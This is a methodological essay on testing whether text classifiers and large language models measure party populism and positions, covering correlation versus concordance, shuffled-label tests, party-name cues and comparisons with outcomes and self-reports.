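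The sample size is also in doubt. The article reports 16 parties, but the p-values in its appendix match a sample of nine. For example, the appendix gives a p-value of 0.051 for the correlation of 0.664 for "Honest". That is correct for nine parties, but with 16 it would be about 0.005. With nine parties, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.71 runs from 0.09 to 0.93.

Researchers can avoid selective reporting by writing down the pairs, the expected direction of each correlation and the weakest correlation that would count as a success before they calculate anything. PopBERT's comparison involved less choice because it had only two dimensions and each survey had an obvious question for each. But POPPA also has three other populism items and an overall score, and a researcher who tried them all would need to report them all.

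### Order and level

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores whether the scores themselves are the same. Lin's concordance coefficient is a stricter statistic that also counts differences in average and in spread:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + (mean of A − mean of B)²)

Suppose experts rate five parties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three invented classifiers score the same parties on the same scale.

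| Classifier's scores | Error | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Every party one point too high | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | Differences halved | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | Two pairs of neighbours swapped | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first two classifiers get the order exactly right, and the correlations do not reveal their errors. A researcher can detect an error in all three cases from the concordance, but also needs the average difference and a comparison of the spreads to identify its type.

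Expert surveys can't validate PopBERT's levels because its averages and the experts' ratings have no common scale. Nobody knows what share of anti-elitist sentences corresponds to an 8 out of 10. The surveys can support the claim that the AfD used more anti-elitist language than the SPD, but not a claim about how much more.

This problem is older than neural networks and also affected Wordscores, a program that places manifestos on a scale based on their words. Words such as "the" occur in every text and get a middling score, so the raw estimates bunch together in the centre. Researchers therefore stretch the estimates, and Bruinsma and Gemenis describe two rival formulas for this. Both keep the parties in the same order but can give them quite different positions. Under the original formula, a party's position also depends on which other manifestos are in the analysis.

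In the recent manifesto study by Corti and Siraj, the language models ranked parties much as experts did, but the level of their scores did not match the experts' ratings well. Corti and Siraj averaged the scores of their three models and compared them with the 2024 CHES ratings for the 25 parties that had a direct counterpart in the survey. The experts' scale runs from 0 (strongly pro-environment) to 10, so they converted each rating x into (10 − x)/2 to match the models' scale of 0 to 5.

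| | Environmental protection | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 95% interval | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.94 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Average difference, models minus experts | +0.74 | +0.83 |
| Average size of the difference, ignoring sign | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Parties within one expert standard deviation | 57% | 39% |

These correlations are much better evidence than PopBERT's because they cover more parties. They also persist when Corti and Siraj leave out parties whose manifestos were badly scanned, very short or otherwise doubtful. Some of the agreement may come from information about the parties in the models' training data, since each batch of sentences carried the party's name.

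The models placed parties about three quarters of a point greener than the experts did. That is about 1.5 points on the experts' original scale, which could easily change how a party is classified when a cutoff is used. Pew Research Center, for instance, counts a party as populist if it scores 7.0 or more on its CHES measure, so an upward shift of 1.5 points on that scale would reclassify a party at 6 as populist.

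Corti and Siraj consider the difference between parties' promises and their records the main cause, which would explain why almost all of the gap is in one direction. It can't explain why the size of the gap depends on the model, and the three models differed even more on climate change than on environmental protection, with average gaps from 0.51 to 1.12. Corti and Siraj acknowledge that the instrument may be partly responsible. They also cite earlier research in which manifestos and expert surveys diverged, but the bias it documented was towards the centre, which would make green parties look less green rather than more.

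The same score may represent different positions on the two scales. The models had to score a neutral or hostile sentence 0, whereas a party in the middle of the experts' scale gets 2.5 after conversion. This rule doesn't explain the gap, because taken literally it should have lowered the models' green scores for parties.

Hand coding could separate these explanations. If people scoring the same sentences by the same rules also placed the parties 0.7 points higher than the experts did, the gap would come from the manifestos or the scale. If their scores were close to the experts', the models would be the source of the gap.

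Subtracting 0.74 from every party's score would still leave substantial errors. On environmental protection, the models' scores were spread about as widely as the experts' (a ratio of 1.01), and the correlation between the two was 0.86. The differences remaining after the subtraction would therefore have a standard deviation √(1 + 1.01² − 2 × 0.86 × 1.01), or 0.53, times that of the experts' scores across parties. This means that the typical error would be about half as large as a party's typical distance from the average.

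The last row of the table compares the models with individual experts. If expert ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert's rating will be within one standard deviation of the experts' average about 68% of the time. The models' ratings were within that range for 13 of 23 parties (57%) on environmental protection, not far below the rate for a single expert, but for only 9 of 23 (39%) on climate change.

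Models that match experts on one quantity may not match them on another, even when the texts are the same. The rank correlation between the models' and the experts' estimates of salience (how much attention an issue gets) was only 0.45 for environmental protection and 0.04 for climate change.

### Comparison with hand-graded speeches

Researchers can avoid the mismatch between conduct and text by using human ratings of the same texts. The Global Populism Database contains speeches by presidents and prime ministers from many countries. Trained coders read each speech in full and grade it from 0 (little or no populism) to 2 (strong populism throughout). Jung and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce these grades. They gave each model the coders' training material, including ten example speeches with scores and explanations, and had it grade each of 12 other speeches five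 times. These were one campaign, one famous, one international and one ribbon-cutting speech each from the United Kingdom, Turkey and Montenegro.

| | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Concordance | Average size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.974 | 0.794 | 0.947 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 0.943 | 0.847 | 0.894 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 0.961 | 0.761 | 0.954 | 0.13 |
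| Llama 4 Scout | 0.608 | 0.374 | 0.460 | 0.41 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 ranked the speeches slightly better than the other version of GPT-5 did, but its scores were further from the coders' grades. Most models also scored speeches near 0 too high and speeches near 2 too low.

Jung and colleagues conclude that the best models are on a par with expert coders. The figures are impressive, but the test was easier than the number of speeches suggests. The British and Montenegrin speeches cluster near zero, so most of the variation comes from four Turkish speeches. As with party F in the invented example, a few high values can produce a very high Pearson correlation. The rank correlations are lower partly because many speeches are tied at the bottom. The study is good evidence that these models can tell a strongly populist speech from an ordinary one, but much weaker evidence that they can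 grade the speeches in between.

Jung and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.011 for GPT-5's correlation of 0.974, but this measures only the variation between five runs on the same 12 speeches, and doesn't include the uncertainty from having so few speeches. They also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.969 for a group of six "coders", made up of the average human grade and the five runs. Ten of the 15 pairs in this group compare the model with itself. Llama 4 Scout reaches 0.646 on this measure, well above its concordance of 0.460 with the human grades, because its runs agree with one another.

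### What to report

A researcher who compares a classifier with an expert survey should report the number of parties, a confidence interval, the exact survey questions and the dates with every correlation. Erhard and colleagues, for example, compared POPPA's first wave with a four-year term, but the wave covers only the first year of that term.

A plot of six parties, or even 25, can label every one. Readers can then see whether the relationship depends on a single party and which parties the two measures disagree about. Those parties' speeches are a good place to start reading, since a disagreement may come from the classifier, the experts or a party that behaves differently in parliament than elsewhere.

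Researchers should report the rank correlation alongside the Pearson correlation. If both measures use the same scale, researchers should add the average difference and the ratio of the spreads. If the scales differ, they should state that the comparison is only of relative positions.

The strictest test is the correlation within party families, such as the greens or the radical right. Suppose experts give three mainstream parties anti-elitism scores of 1, 2 and 3, and three radical parties 8, 9 and 10. A classifier gives the first group 3, 2 and 1, and the second 10, 9 and 8. The overall correlation is 0.90 because the classifier separates mainstream parties from radical ones, even though it reverses the order within each family.

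The same question arises for the manifesto study, where the models gave most green, left-wing and social-democratic parties between 4.2 and 4.7, Christian democrats 3.0 to 3.3, and the radical-right parties of Germany, Austria, Italy and Spain between 0.2 and 1.65. Someone who knew only a party's family could guess its score fairly well. To test whether a classifier also detects differences between parties in the same family, a researcher can subtract the family's average from each party's score, do the same with the experts' ratings, and correlate what is left. The Bundestag has too few parties for this, so a test of PopBERT would also need German-language parliaments in other countries.

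## Scores that match the experts without measuring the concept

A classifier can agree closely with an expert survey and still not detect populism in the texts. This can happen when experts supplied its training labels, because it then reproduces their opinions. It can also happen with a large language model, which may have learned enough about well-known parties in training to rank them without using their texts. The correlation with the survey looks equally good in both cases, so a researcher has to test for each problem separately.

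### A populism score without hand-coding

PopBERT's coders needed five and a half months to label sentences in a single language. A much cheaper method for scoring party manifestos appeared online in 2021. Di Cocco and Monechi (2022), who devised it, later amended it in *Corrigendum and addendum to: How Populist are Parties?*

Di Cocco and Monechi collected 268 manifestos, mostly from 2002 to 2019, from 99 parties in Austria, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They took their labels from the PopuList, in which experts record which European parties are populist. They labeled every sentence from a listed party as populist and every sentence from the other parties as not populist, except for a few ambiguous parties that they left out of the training data.

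They reduced each sentence to the word stems it contained and trained a separate model for each country on 70% of the sentences. The model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees that classify a sentence by whether it contains particular words. It classified the remaining 30% of the sentences, and a party's populism score was the share of its sentences in that set that the model assigned to a populist party.

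The scores agreed well with expert ratings of the same parties.

| Expert rating | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-elitism, CHES 2017 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| People versus elite, CHES 2017 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.87 |
| Combined populism score, POPPA 2018 | 0.84 | 0.71 to 0.91 |

These correlations are about as high as PopBERT's and are estimated much more precisely, because they cover many more parties. A researcher who relied on this check alone would have to prefer the classifier that needed no hand-coding.

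Yet most of its "populist" training labels were wrong. Jankowski and Huber (2023), in *When Correlation Is Not Enough*, cite Rooduijn and Pauwels, who hand-coded European manifestos and found that only about 15% of the content was populist in even the most populist one.

### Where the agreement comes from

Jankowski and Huber set out the problem in three equations, for a party p at election t:

score of p at t = PopuList label of p + error for p at t

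PopuList label of p = POPPA rating of p + difference between the two expert sources

score of p at t = POPPA rating of p + difference + error

The PopuList and POPPA both record specialists' judgments, and they agree closely. The better a classifier learns to match the PopuList, the more closely its scores also follow POPPA. A high correlation between the scores and POPPA therefore mostly confirms that two groups of experts agree.

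The errors were larger than they appear in the equations. The AfD is on the list, so its label is 1, but its score was 0.21, an error of −0.79. The correlation can stay high despite errors of this size because it needs only a gap between the scores of listed and unlisted parties. Each party's score is the share of its sentences that the model classifies as coming from a populist party, which is the true-positive rate for a listed party and the false-positive rate for an unlisted one. Any model that does somewhat better than guessing will produce a gap, and averaging over many sentences makes even a small gap reliable.

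The error term also contains everything the method adds to the PopuList, since a researcher can look up whether a party is on the list without machine learning. The score was attractive because it showed degrees of populism and changes between elections. But all listed parties have the same label at every election, so these differences can only come from the errors. They would still be informative if the model flagged more sentences when a party's language became more populist. Whether it did depends on what it had learned to detect.

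### Inspecting the words

Jankowski and Huber looked at feature importance, which measures how much each word helps the trees separate the two groups of sentences.

| Country | Five most important words |
|---|---|
| Germany | "link" (the stem of "left" and of Die Linke), "afd", "public", "social", "employed" |
| Netherlands | Four party names and "Netherlands" |
| Spain | Four Catalan words and one other |
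| France, Italy | No recognisable theme |

The German model flagged every test sentence that contained "afd". These made up 70.7% of the AfD sentences it flagged, and without them the party's score falls from 0.21 to 0.07. The AfD could therefore raise its populism score by mentioning itself more often. The model also flagged 143 of the 147 Die Linke sentences that contained "link", and these made up about a quarter of the sentences it flagged for that party.

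The only Catalan manifestos in the Spanish training data came from En Comú Podem, a party that counted as populist. The model therefore learned to treat Catalan as a sign of populism and gave the party a score of 0.94. Di Cocco and Monechi left Spain's regionalist parties out of their comparison with the experts, partly because of the language, so this error didn't inflate the published correlations.

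An obvious repair is to delete the party names and train again. Jankowski and Huber (2022) did this for Germany in their appendix, removing seven of the 8,342 word stems and using gradient boosting, a related algorithm. The F1 on test sentences fell from 0.49 to 0.45. The new model relied more on words such as "employed", "social" and "market economy", because 87% of the German sentences with a populist label came from left-wing manifestos. Its ten highest-scoring sentences all came from Die Linke and included demands for higher minimum benefits and a ban on weapons exports. Jankowski and Huber found no particular populist sentiment in any of them. The AfD now scored only slightly higher than the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats.

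After the bad cue was removed, the model relied on the next most useful difference between the two groups of parties instead of learning the right cue. Di Cocco and Monechi had already warned that their score probably understated the AfD's populism because Die Linke supplied more of the training sentences.

The appendix also reports an accidental test of consistency. The German data contained Die Linke's 2005 manifesto twice, once divided into sentences and once into longer paragraphs. One version received a high populism score and the other a very low one.

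Feature inspection is better at identifying a bad model than at confirming a good one. "Afd" at the top of the list is clear evidence of a shortcut. If the top word had been "elite", the model might have detected anti-elitism, or it might have learned an insult that one party often uses. The researcher would have to read the sentences containing the word to find out which.

### Giving the parties each other's manifestos

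The strongest evidence against the method came from a mistake in the Austrian data, where 23 of the 27 manifestos were labelled with the wrong party or year. All five texts labelled as manifestos of the Freedom Party (FPÖ), a radical-right populist party, came from the Social Democrats or the conservative People's Party. The FPÖ's 2013 manifesto was labelled as the Greens'.

The FPÖ still received high populism scores, even though all the "FPÖ" texts used to train the model came from other parties. The real FPÖ manifestos scored low when they were labelled as those of a non-populist party. The most important word in the Austrian model was the abbreviation of the People's Party, whose manifestos made up three of the five supposed FPÖ texts. Jankowski and Huber read all five and found little populist language, except, in part, in a manifesto the Social Democrats wrote while in opposition.

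Jankowski and Huber then repeated the mistake on purpose. In each country, they shuffled the manifestos among the party labels at random, so a Christian Democratic manifesto might end up under the AfD's name. They trained the model on the shuffled data, calculated a score for each label and correlated the scores with the expert ratings. They did this 500 times per country.

Nearly every round produced a strong correlation. Within countries, the scores from shuffled texts correlated with POPPA at 0.69 on average, and with V-Party, an expert survey with a separate rating for each election, at 0.56. If the scores depended on populism in the texts, the AfD label should have scored high only when it received a populist manifesto.

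The shuffled correlation is a better baseline than zero. In Austria, Germany, Italy and Spain, the correct manifestos did not produce a significantly higher correlation with POPPA than shuffled ones. In France and the Netherlands they did, by a substantial margin, so the correct texts contributed something there, though not necessarily information about populism. Jankowski and Huber point out that a model may simply find it easier to separate populist from other parties when each has its own texts, and the Dutch model relied heavily on party names.

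The way the data were split probably explains much of the result. The researchers split them by sentence rather than by manifesto, so 70% of each manifesto went into training and the rest into the test. Each manifesto has its own topics, slogans and names, so a model trained on most of it can often recognise the rest, which raises the scores on held-out sentences. This works just as well when the manifesto carries another party's label.

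Holding out all of a party's manifestos would have been a harder test, because the model would have had to detect populism in a party absent from its training data. With shuffled texts, it should then do no better than chance. Of the 91 parties with scores, 75 were in the training data.

It also matters what a researcher shuffles. Jankowski and Huber kept the list of populist parties fixed and moved the texts, which shows how much of the correlation comes from the list. If they had instead drawn up random lists of "populist" parties and left each text with its own party, the scores would have followed the random lists, and their average correlation with POPPA would have been close to zero. The real correlation of 0.84 would have looked impressive by comparison, even though the model still relied on party names and Catalan.

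### The score as a proxy

In their corrigendum, Di Cocco and Monechi correct the labelling errors and concede that their simplified labels can bias the correlations with expert scores. They also report that random labelling reduces those correlations significantly.

Both sides can be right, because if shuffling lowers a correlation from, say, 0.84 to 0.69, the texts matter but most of the agreement remains without them. The published 0.84 pools parties from several countries, while 0.69 is an average of correlations within countries, so the drop has to be calculated country by country. Jankowski and Huber did this and found a clear difference in only two of the six countries.

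The other defence is that the score was only ever a proxy for populism. Di Cocco and Monechi wrote in the original article that the score measured how closely a manifesto resembles those of populist parties. To show that this resemblance tracks populism, they hand-coded the Italian manifestos sentence by sentence, trained a second model on those labels, and found that the two models' party scores correlated at 0.88.

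This evidence, which Jankowski and Huber explicitly leave out of their discussion, is better than the expert surveys because the second model's labels did not come from the list. But it covers only one country and again compares whole parties. If listed parties use more populist sentences than others, a model that detects listed parties by any means will agree with one that detects populist sentences. Correlating the scores among the listed parties alone, or across elections for the same party, would have been more informative.

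Proxies can be acceptable. Jankowski and Huber mention studies that use distrust of politicians as a proxy for populism when nothing better is available. A thermometer works because temperature changes the length of its column of liquid. How often a party's name appears in its manifesto doesn't depend on how populist the party is, so a change in that count isn't evidence of a change in populism.

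PopBERT avoids this circularity because its coders labelled individual sentences rather than parties, so swapping party names between speeches would not change any label in its training data. It could still have learned related shortcuts, because three quarters of the marks for right-wing ideology went to sentences by AfD deputies. Researchers could repeat the simplest of the German checks by recalculating each party's average without the sentences that name a party. If the AfD's lead on anti-elitism shrank sharply, PopBERT would have some of the same problem.

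### Ranking parties without reading anything

Large language models don't need a list of populist parties, because they have learned a great deal about parties from their training text. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) shows how far this knowledge goes by repeating seven published studies with current models. One of the models was JEV, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers and reports a probability for each instead of writing text.

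In one of the seven, originally by Di Leo and colleagues, the model sees only the names and countries of two parties and has to decide which was more right-wing in a given year. Denney and DiGiuseppe used 347,801 pairs of European parties from nine election years between 1979 and 2019. They converted the answers into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each party a position λ such that:

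log odds that party i is judged more right-wing than party j = λᵢ − λⱼ

If the positions differ by 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so the first party should win about 73% of the time. The table shows how well the resulting scales matched expert placements from CHES and its predecessors, averaged over the eight election years for which these placements exist.

| Model | Average correlation with experts |
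|---|---|
| JEV | 0.877 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.844 |
| GPT-3.5, in the original study | 0.772 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.755 |

JEV's correlation with the experts was between 0.856 and 0.891 in every year. PopBERT's best correlation was 0.872, and the models that Corti and Siraj used to score manifestos reached 0.86 for environmental protection. The figures are not directly comparable, because JEV scored left-right position, which is probably the best-known fact about a party, and the other studies measured different things. But JEV's results do show that a model can reach a correlation this high without using any text written by the parties.

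### Remembered ratings or general knowledge

A model could rank parties in this way because it has memorised the experts' ratings, which are public, or because it draws on information about the parties from news reports and encyclopaedias. Denney and DiGiuseppe tried to separate these explanations by comparing parties that CHES covers with parties it doesn't. A model relying on memorised CHES ratings should do better on the covered parties. Since the others have no CHES rating, the researchers used positions calculated from coded manifestos as the benchmark for both groups. JEV's scale correlated with these positions at 0.618 for covered parties and 0.469 for the rest, a gap of 0.149 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.255).

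Memorisation would produce this result, but there is another possible cause. Of the 966 cases (one party in one year) without a rating, 774 came from countries that CHES did not survey that year, and the model may know less about those countries' politics in general. Denney and DiGiuseppe conclude that the comparison cannot separate recall from salience (how prominent a party is). A narrower comparison would use only the remaining 192 cases and match them with covered parties of similar size in the same countries.

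They also had indirect evidence against memorisation from a different task, classifying the attack type in 37,709 terrorist incidents. Human coders had labelled 11% of the incidents "Unknown". A model that had memorised their labels should have reproduced "Unknown" as readily as the others, but JEV used it for only 0.17% of incidents when given only the category names. Researchers can run similar checks elsewhere, for instance by testing whether a model reproduces ratings known to be mistakes.

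*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu 2025) provides some evidence that models can do more than recall ratings. Three models compared 123 US federal agencies in pairs and chose the one "perceived to be more liberal". Their scales correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with a 2014 survey of federal executives, but the models could have memorised that survey too. Wu also had one model compare how far people see the agencies as knowledge institutions. No earlier survey of these agencies had measured this, so the model had no ratings to recall. These scores helped to predict which agencies suffered mass layoffs in 2025, even after accounting for ideology, budget and staff. The models had been released before the layoffs began.

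Wu wants the model to use this general knowledge, because the aim is to replace a survey of reputations that nobody can now conduct. But this knowledge, in any form, contaminates the scores if a researcher wants to measure what a party wrote. If a model scores a manifesto by recalling what journalists think of the party, the score may be quite accurate, but the model would give the same score to a manifesto that broke with the party's past.

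### Knowing the order but not the level

Models' knowledge of parties seems particularly likely to produce high correlations. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven models how much emphasis four Japanese and four South Korean parties placed on various issues in their manifestos. The models did not see the manifestos. The correct answers came from the Manifesto Project, whose coders record the share of each manifesto devoted to each issue. Attia and Chudziak grouped these shares into four levels, from under 1% to over 10%.

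The table compares the models with a program that always gives the same answer, chosen to score as well as possible.

| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis, out of four | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party on the four levels | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level of the truth | 58.8% | 80.7% |

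The models were much better than the constant answer at comparing parties but worse at placing a single party. Most of their errors overstated an issue's priority. They called an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, when this was true in 33.7% of cases. Because the errors were fairly consistent, the order of the parties was often still right. When Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the levels a model gave them, the top party was correct in 53% of the 36 cases with a clear winner, although only 24% of the levels in those cases were correct.

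The models placed 95.6% of the parties correctly once the prompt included the coded levels. Since that prompt contained the answers, the result mainly shows that the models could apply the scale. Attia and Chudziak suggest that people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but rarely state what percentage of a manifesto deals with welfare.

The study covers only eight parties and measures emphasis rather than position, so it is a narrow basis for conclusions about populism scores. If the pattern holds more widely, correlation with an expert survey is close to the most lenient test for a model that relies on reputation, because it ignores whether the scores are too high or too low overall. Reliance on reputation might also help explain why Corti and Siraj's models matched the experts' ranking of parties better than the levels of the experts' scores.

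### When the prompt names the party

A model that labels texts can use what it has learned about a party only if it can identify which party is speaking. The prompt often names the party, as it did in Corti and Siraj's study. This name is a party cue, and a researcher can measure its effect by presenting the same sentences with no name, with the right name and with another party's name.

In this invented example, a model scores sentences for anti-elitism, 500 from each of two parties. Party A has a reputation for populism and Party B is in government.

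| Sentences written by | No name shown | Shown as Party A | Shown as Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Party B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

With the correct names, the parties' average scores are 0.36 and 0.16, a gap of 0.20. Without names the gap is 0.10, so the names account for half of the original gap. The scores with names might well agree better with an expert survey, because the experts know the parties' reputations too. A researcher who chose between the two prompts by how well their scores correlate with the survey could therefore choose the worse measure of the texts.

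Hiding the party's name can make a sentence unclear. "They have had eight years to fix this" is an attack on an elite if an opposition deputy says it about the government, but not if a minister says it about a football association. One solution is to give the model the relevant fact, such as "the speaker belongs to the opposition", without naming the party. Swapping names can also produce implausible combinations, such as a Green manifesto that demands cheaper petrol, so it is best to measure the effect of the name on sentences that either party could plausibly have written.

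### Separating reading from reputation

Even if the prompt omits the party's name, the text may still contain it, because deputies mention their own party, leaders and slogans. A researcher can replace all of these with neutral placeholders for every party and check whether the scores change. If they hardly change, explicit names were not responsible for the agreement with the experts. The scores may still not measure the concept, however. In the German manifestos, the retrained model switched from party names to left-wing vocabulary.

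Researchers can test how much of a party's identity remains by having the model guess the party from the masked text. With equal numbers of texts from six parties, random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. If the model does no better, the parties' reputations can hardly explain the scores. A much higher success rate is harder to interpret, because populist language is also a clue that the text comes from a populist party.

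A name-only baseline shows how much agreement with the experts is available without any text. The researcher asks the same model for the same rating on the same scale, but supplies only the party's name and country. Suppose a model's scores for 25 manifestos correlate with the experts' ratings at 0.86, its name-only scores correlate with them at 0.88, and the two sets of scores correlate with each other at 0.90. The partial correlation measures what the text-based scores add once the name-only scores are accounted for:

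(0.86 − 0.90 × 0.88) / √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.88²)) = 0.33

With 25 parties, the 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from about −0.09 to 0.65, so it is unclear whether reading the manifestos added anything. Even a partial correlation of zero would not prove that the model ignored them. Most manifestos fit their party's reputation, so a perfect reader would produce scores much like those of someone who knew only the party names. A low value does show that the expert survey cannot distinguish reading the manifestos from knowing the names, and that the evidence has to come from other tests, such as swapping the names or using manifestos that break with a party's past.

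Testing on material newer than the model also offers protection, but how much depends on what is new. If an old party publishes a new manifesto, the model cannot have memorised the text or what commentators wrote about it, although it can still use the party's reputation. The model also cannot have memorised the ratings in a new wave of an expert survey. But if most parties keep roughly the same rating, a model that has memorised the previous wave will do well on the new one.

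The cases where a rating has changed are therefore the most useful. Denney and DiGiuseppe asked models to reproduce the V-Dem project's 2023 expert ratings of democracy from country names alone. JEV matched 54% of the ratings exactly, but only 36% of those that had changed since the previous year. Rapid change may also be harder for anyone to rate, which could explain some of the drop.

The protection is also temporary. Weidmann and colleagues, who designed the democracy test, used a version of the ratings that V-Dem released after their models were trained. By the time Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the test, the newer models had been trained after that release, so their training data might have included the ratings. A researcher who reuses an old test with a new model has to check again that the ratings were released after the model was trained.

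A party founded after the model's training is the hardest case for a model that relies on reputation, but such parties are rare and seldom completely unknown. For example, Sahra Wagenknecht launched a party under her own name in January 2024. The training data of a model trained in 2023 would contain nothing about the party but a great deal about its founder. To test whether the model bases its scores on the new party's speeches, a researcher would have to hide her name as well as the party's.

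## Comparison with outcomes, self-reports and change over time

Besides consulting experts, researchers can compare a classifier's scores with outside evidence: events recorded for other reasons, what the people who wrote the texts report about themselves, or changes over time that theory predicts.

Desai and colleagues illustrate predictive and hypothesis validity with an invented study in which a model labels survey answers by how safe people feel in their neighbourhood. The labels should be related to working street lamps (predictive) and to social cohesion (hypothesis). Neither relationship should be perfect, since people can feel unsafe on a well-lit street.

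### An outcome that nobody had to judge

In 2007, 187 students at an American university went on four-minute speed dates and then said which partners they wanted to exchange contact details with. *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* (Matz, Peters and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of 964 of these dates to test whether GPT-4 could tell which pairs had matched (both said yes). Four people rated 500 of the same transcripts, and a separate group watched the videos.

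| | Correlation with actual matches | Correlation with the daters' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, transcripts | 0.12 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| People, transcripts | 0.13 | 0.33 on average |
| People, videos | 0.31 | 0.46 on average |

GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human judges' ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, so GPT-4 agreed with people more than with the outcome. If GPT-4 and the transcript readers shared only some ability to detect matches, their ratings would correlate at about 0.12 × 0.13, or 0.016, so nearly all of their agreement must come from something else.

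Some of the agreement between GPT-4 and the human judges came from cues that misled both. Both gave higher ratings to dates with more positive wording (correlations of 0.28 for GPT-4 and 0.19 for the judges), although positive wording had almost no relation to matching (0.05). Both also overlooked talk about money, which was one of the strongest signs that a pair would not match. Pita attributes the agreement to a "shared folk theory" of attraction and gives negation as the misleading cue. That example fits GPT-4 better than the judges, because words such as "not" were clearly associated with lower ratings from GPT-4 (−0.29) but barely with lower ratings from the judges (−0.06).

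The correlations with matching are low partly because matching is a yes-or-no outcome. Only 23% of pairs matched, so even ratings that ranked every matched pair above every unmatched pair would have a correlation of about 0.72 with matching, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve. Dividing the correlation of 0.12 by this maximum gives 0.17, which is still below the lowest correlation between GPT-4 and the human judges.

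Matching is also not the same as attraction, because a pair fails to match when only one person is interested. The daters' ratings, which they gave right after each date, are probably closer to the construct. People who read the transcripts predicted those ratings better than GPT-4 did, although the two predicted matches about equally well. Whether GPT-4 is as good as a human reader therefore depends on which criterion the researcher chooses.

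### What organisations report about themselves

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina used self-reports as the criterion. Between February 2020 and April 2021, the European Commission received 857 submissions to its consultation on regulating AI. For 348 of them, the submitter had also answered survey questions about safety, rights and explainability (whether people can find out how an AI system reached a result). The researchers had Qwen3.5, a large language model, score each submission from 0 to 5 on the same three topics, and repeated this five times.

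| | Agreement between runs | Correlation with survey | 95% interval | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.995 | 0.029 | −0.08 to 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Rights | 0.996 | 0.176 | 0.07 to 0.28 | 0.080 |
| Explainability | 0.994 | 0.097 | −0.01 to 0.20 | 0.041 |

The intervals, calculated here from the correlations and the sample size, rule out a strong relationship on any of the three topics. Random noise in the survey answers can't explain such low correlations, because a perfect measure would still reach about 0.71 if only half of the variation in the answers were real.

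The scores also distinguished poorly between topics. The model's rights score correlated with the survey answer on explainability at 0.162, almost as strongly as with the answer on rights. Its safety score was unrelated to all three answers.

One interpretation is that the model failed as a substitute for the survey. The model judged whether a text talks about safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were. A trade association might write ten pages about safety certification without being worried, and a worried charity might write only about privacy and get a 0 for safety. The scores are therefore unsuitable for finding out what these organisations think.

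The model may instead have correctly measured how much concern the organisations express in public, which is a different construct. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina consider this possible because the gaps between text and survey scores differed by type of organisation. To calculate the gaps, they standardised the scores from each source, averaged them over the three topics and subtracted the survey average from the text average.

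| | Number | Average gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business associations | 38 | +1.00 | 0.68 to 1.33 |
| NGOs | 65 | −0.15 | −0.39 to 0.09 |
| Academics | 48 | −0.20 | −0.52 to 0.11 |
| Public authorities | 15 | −0.70 | −1.32 to −0.07 |

They suggest that businesses have reasons to look responsible to regulators and investors and that authorities avoid sounding alarmist, but they acknowledge that their design cannot identify motives.

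These gaps are weaker evidence for the second reading than they seem. A group that reports little concern in the survey will have a positive gap even if the model's text scores are random. For example, a group with an average text score (0) and a survey score of −1 has a gap of +1. The business associations may have written more about risks than other groups, or they may only have reported less concern. Comparing the groups' text and survey averages separately would show which happened.

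A better test of the second reading would be to have people rate how much concern each submission expresses. If the model's scores agreed with those ratings, the scores would be a reasonable measure of public expression, and the low correlation with the survey would be a finding about the organisations. If they didn't agree, the model would have failed on both readings.

Rewording the prompt made little difference. A revised version told the model to predict the survey answers and gave it detailed scale definitions and worked examples. The correlations then ranged from 0.046 to 0.163, compared with 0.029 to 0.176 before. Perhaps the submissions don't contain much information about the survey answers.

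The same distinction applies to PopBERT, a classifier built to measure populist language. A low correlation between its scores for deputies' speeches and the deputies' answers to a questionnaire on populist attitudes would count against a study that used PopBERT to find out what deputies believe, but not against PopBERT as a measure of their language.

### What happens when a party enters government

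A party's anti-elitism score should usually fall when it enters government. Behler and Guenther (2025), in *From Weimar to Today*, provide a test of this for PopBERT. They ran it on 201,102 Bundestag speeches from 1991 to 2018, calculated the share of flagged sentences in each speech, and fitted a regression of this form:

anti-elitism = party effect + year effect + θ × (1 if the party is in government, otherwise 0)

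The party effects absorb lasting differences between parties, and the year effects absorb anything that influenced all parties in the same year. The estimate of θ therefore depends on parties that moved into or out of government. The estimate was −0.44 standard deviations, a clear drop, as expected. People-centrism hardly changed (+0.03), so PopBERT's two main scores do not always move together.

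In speeches from the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, the drop in anti-elitism was only 0.05. Perhaps PopBERT works less well on older language, or perhaps joining a short-lived coalition did less to change how Weimar parties spoke.

A successful prediction can be misleading. In an invented example, a classifier often mistakes ordinary criticism of the government for populism, and a party uses the same amount of populist language in opposition and in government.

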